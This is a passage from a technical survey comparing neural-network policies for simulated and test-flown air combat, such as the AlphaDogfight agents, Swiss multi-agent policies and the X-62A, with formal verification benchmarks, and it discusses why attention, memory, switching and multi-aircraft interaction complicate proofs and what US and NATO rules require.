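Some neural networks proposed for air combat have no more neurons than the networks in the ARCH competition. They would still be harder to verify, because many use attention or memory, switch between several policies and react to other neural-controlled aircraft. US and NATO rules call for testing and evaluation of such systems, but not formal proof.

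Armed forces and their suppliers rarely disclose the networks in fielded systems, so this comparison relies on research papers. Every policy below with a published size has run only in simulation.

### Policies with published sizes

In 2020, DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials set AI agents against each other in simulated one-on-one dogfights between F-16 fighter jets. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second and beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. The entry has three control policies and a selector that chooses between them ten times a second. Each control policy has a single hidden layer of 12,288 ReLU neurons and sends commands to the aircraft's flight controls 50 times a second. The simulator supplies the positions, speeds and angles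 of both aircraft without sensor noise.

Two Swiss projects use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in a shared environment. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a two-dimensional simulation in which each of two aircraft types has a fight policy and an escape policy. A commander network selects the policy each aircraft uses.

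Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues instead use a realistic flight model in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One of the researchers works for armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. In 1,000 simulated battles with ten aircraft on each side, their agents won 83% and lost 11%. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025) reports an 80% win rate for similar F-16 agents in battles of the same size.

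| Policy | Aircraft in training | Largest test | Hidden neurons | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, control | 1 against 1 | 1 against 1 | 12,288 in one layer | states of both aircraft |
| Lockheed Martin, selector | 1 against 1 | 1 against 1 | 7,168 in one layer | part of the same data |
| Swiss 2D, fight | 2 against 2 | 5 against 5 | first layer of 100, plus attention | 25 or 27 values on three aircraft |
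| Swiss 2D, plain network for comparison | 2 against 2 | 2 against 2 | 2 layers of 500 | same as the fight policy |
| Swiss 3D, control | 1 against 1 | 10 against 10 | 2 layers of 200, plus attention of size 200 | own aircraft and nearest enemy |
| Swiss 3D, commander | 3 against 3 | 10 against 10 | same | own aircraft, two nearest enemies, nearest friend |

Chinese researchers have proposed similar designs. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) mentions work by Xuan and Ke (2022) on attacking and defending drone swarms and work by Zhao and colleagues (2022) on drone dogfights. Selmonaj and colleagues cite an attention-based policy for drone combat by Jiang and colleagues (2023) and a method by Hu and Sun (2024) in which drones communicate. The size comparison below uses only the American and Swiss designs.

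### Networks that have flown fighter jets

AI agents have also flown the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, they completed 12 test flights in December 2022. DARPA (2023) lists EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as developers of algorithms that flew. DARPA reports that in 2023 and 2024 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

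DARPA's announcements do not give the sizes of these networks, but the type of one is public. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) reports that a team from the Air Force and MIT trained a liquid time-constant network for live flight within six months. Such a network is recurrent, and its neurons respond faster or slower depending on their input.

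Search, a US Air Force test pilot, also explains that the X-62A's agents received the opponent's state directly, probably as fewer than 100 values. Real sensors could supply megabits of data per second. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the aircraft's AI agents have since used data from an infrared sensor, carrying out 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026.

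DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a converted standard F-16. Tests with several AI-controlled aircraft were still to come. The dogfights against a human pilot therefore involved two aircraft but only one neural-controlled agent, as in the ARCH competition's two-vehicle problems.

Learned policies have controlled several real aircraft at once on a smaller scale. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* describes quadrotors that used policies trained in simulation to fly in formation and chase each other.

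### Features that complicate a proof

The closed-loop results for NNV, POLAR, CORA and JuliaReach in the earlier sections all use feedforward networks. None involves memory, attention, graph networks, camera images, sampled actions or learned messages. The tools may be able to handle these features, but there is no closed-loop result to compare with a military policy that has them.

Memory adds variables to the joint state. The commander in the two-dimensional Swiss simulation is a recurrent network. If it stored 100 values, the proof would have to cover those as well as the four variables that describe the aircraft's motion. Feeding past readings into a feedforward network has a similar effect. Search's final design for a simulated F-16 uses the latest four sets of nine distance readings, so a tool would have to track 27 older readings.

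Researchers have used star sets, which NNV also uses, to analyse recurrent networks on their own. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends reachability analysis to a closed loop. Its method can compute reachable sets exactly for ReLU networks, but it models the vehicle's motion with a second recurrent network, so the proof covers a learned approximation of the vehicle. Hosseini and colleagues, who tested up to four agents with memory, used equations of motion instead.

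An attention module scores how relevant each input is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to combine the inputs. The weights depend on the inputs, so a verification tool has to multiply uncertain quantities together. Suppose two neighbours' inputs are both 10, and each weight can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The combined value is always 10 because the weights add up to one, but a tool that treats the weights' ranges as independent would get 6 to 14. CORA's polynomial zonotopes and POLAR's Taylor models can represent products of uncertain quantities, so they might lose less precision.

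According to *Flying by Inference* (2026), recent work on teams of drones uses attention or graph-based representations to capture how the vehicles depend on each other. A graph network combines information from each drone's neighbours, so the number of inputs grows with the number of neighbours. If the drones exchange information twice, each one also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. A drone could then depend on up to 36 others if each has six neighbours.

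The Swiss policies avoid this growth by using data on a fixed number of nearby aircraft. But the nearest aircraft can change during a battle. With ten aircraft on each side, there are 810 ways to fill the commander's places for the nearest enemy, the second nearest enemy and the nearest friend (10 × 9 × 9). A tool has to account for every combination that its computed set makes possible.

With camera or infrared images, a proof also needs a mathematical model of how the aircraft's position produces the image. If the policy network receives a target position that other software has calculated from the image, rather than the image itself, the network can stay small, but the proof has to include errors in that position. D'Urso reported that the X-62A's agents used infrared data, but that report doesn't show whether their networks received images or calculated positions. The closest closed-loop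 case above is CLIPPER's braking test, which had only one vehicle.

Many reinforcement learning methods train a policy to output a probability for each action, and the agent then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. If it still does so in flight, a proof that a collision can never happen must cover every action with a probability above zero, however small. The fight policy in the two-dimensional simulation chooses among 117 movements per step, combining 13 heading changes with nine speeds. If all of them were possible at every step, the proof would provide almost no information about the network. One remedy is to always take the most probable action, much as Lockheed Martin's selector chooses the control policy with the highest output. The other remedy is to prove a limit on the probability of a collision, as Farooq and Iqbal did for decision trees.

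With learned messages, one agent's output becomes another's input, so uncertainty about one drone can spread to others too far away to detect it. Lost messages add more cases, since five messages that may or may not arrive give 32 combinations in a single step. Farooq and Iqbal's drones exchange learned messages, but the proof does not cover their networks.

Some of the four tools have handled switching between networks in the VerticalCAS problem, but only for one aircraft. In the air combat designs, several aircraft can switch independently. If ten aircraft have three control policies each, there are 59,049 possible combinations of policies every time the commander decides.

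### Is the number of neurons the main gap?

The table compares two of these policies with the ARCH quadrotor, which CORA and CROWN-Reach have verified. The state-variable counts for the fighter jets assume Search's F-16 model, which has 13 equations per aircraft.

| | ARCH quadrotor | Swiss 3D control policy | Lockheed Martin control policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 192 | 400, plus attention | 12,288 |
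| Neural-controlled aircraft | 1 | up to 20 | 1 or 2 |
| State variables | 12 | up to 260 | 26 |
| Control steps | 50 | not stated | up to 15,000 |

The Swiss policy's larger differences from the competition's networks are its attention, its switching and the 20 aircraft that react to each other. The number of neurons is clearly not the main obstacle to verifying it. The policy has 400 ordinary neurons, well below the competition's maximum of 1,000, and the attention module does not change that comparison much.

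Lockheed Martin's control policy is a less clear case. It has 64 times as many neurons as the quadrotor's network, but they are all in one layer, so errors in the network analysis cannot build up across layers. With 40 inputs and four outputs, the network would have about 550,000 parameters. The largest image classifier in VNN-COMP is about 250 times that size, although tools analyse it without a control loop.

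Even if the network were shrunk to 192 neurons, the problem would still have 26 state variables and a dogfight of up to 300 s. At 50 commands per second, that makes up to 15,000 control steps, 300 times as many as in the quadrotor problem. No competing tool has proved the CartPole problem for the full initial set, and that problem has only 500 steps.

Pope and colleagues also found evidence that the dogfight itself is very sensitive to small differences. The same network's outputs differed by about one millionth between types of graphics processor, which was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. A difference of one millionth only has to grow by about 0.1% per step to reach 1 after 15,000 steps.

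This sensitivity would affect a proof even if the tool made no over-approximation errors, because the true reachable set becomes large when nearby starting states lead to very different flights. The proof would also have to allow for differences between processors. Pope and colleagues reduced those differences by truncating the policies' outputs to two decimal places. A tool could account for this truncation by adding an error of up to 0.01 to each output, but that would widen the reachable sets further.

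The evidence therefore suggests that architecture, interaction and horizon are larger obstacles than neuron count. This evidence is indirect, because no study described here varied these factors separately for a single combat policy. POLAR's experiments with larger networks also support this conclusion, but only for one quadrotor with a narrow set of initial states.

### A small policy near the verified range

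The escape policy in the two-dimensional Swiss simulation comes closest to what the tools have verified. It has no attention or memory, and its first layer has 100 neurons. The simulator models each aircraft much like the ARCH unicycle, using only position, speed and heading.

The policy uses information about its own aircraft, two enemies and one friend, which together have 16 state variables. If the other three aircraft followed fixed courses from exactly known positions, only the escaping aircraft's four variables would be uncertain, a number within the range of the ARCH problems. A proof for 50 steps would cover 5 s, while a typical training episode lasts up to 300 steps.

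A verification tool would still have to handle nonlinear functions of the aircraft's positions, because the policy's inputs include the angles and distances between them. The policy's outputs are discrete choices, so the tool would also have to follow several branches whenever more than one choice was possible. If networks controlled all four aircraft, the proof would have 16 uncertain variables, more than any closed-loop proof in the competition.

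The plain comparison network for the fight policy has exactly 1,000 neurons, the maximum in the ARCH competition. It performed worse than the version with attention, so in this case a design that is easier to verify would also have been less effective in combat.

A further problem is deciding what a proof should show. In the two-dimensional simulation, an aircraft is lost if a weapon hits it or it reaches the edge of the map, but not if it collides with another aircraft. The rewards in the three-dimensional version penalise hitting the ground, leaving the map and being shot down, but not mid-air collisions. One of the three control policies in Lockheed Martin's agent was penalised for getting too close to its target, mainly to stop it from overshooting. The other two learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

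Training did little to encourage collision avoidance in these policies. A verification tool might quickly find a collision, as ReBAR found unsafe regions for its ten agents that were not trained to avoid collisions. Staying inside the map would be a more suitable first property to check for the escape policy, because its training penalised leaving the map.

### What official rules require

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The 2023 version requires verification, validation, testing and evaluation, but not a formal proof. "Verification" here means checking that a system meets its specification, which developers can also do through tests and reviews, so the term is broader than in the rest of this subject.

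DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Senator Ruben Gallego's summary of the directive, which he says requires weapons to function as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to stop them and resist manipulation by an enemy. A proof could support the first requirement, for example by showing that a drone stays inside its permitted area, but it would cover only the behaviour and conditions in its mathematical model.

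These requirements may be changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing and verification.

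NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of military AI similarly call for testing and assurance of a system's safety, security and robustness throughout its life. They allow established NATO or national certification procedures and do not require a formal proof either.

The X-62A is an example of assurance through testing. Human pilots on board could take over with a safety switch but never had to use it in the dogfights, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Breaking Defense reports that the aircraft also never violated the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight.

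Such results are encouraging but cover only the tested situations. Even if all 27 infrared intercepts in 2026 were safe and independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence). A swarm of small drones would also have no pilot on board to take over.

The X-62A's tests included another safeguard. Bennet (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* that the aircraft followed AI commands within limits set by its users. If conventional software enforces such limits, developers could verify that software separately, however large or complex the policy network is. For a swarm, though, limits on each aircraft's own speed or altitude would not be enough to prevent collisions. The software would also have to account for the positions of other aircraft, so developers would again have to verify how the aircraft interact.
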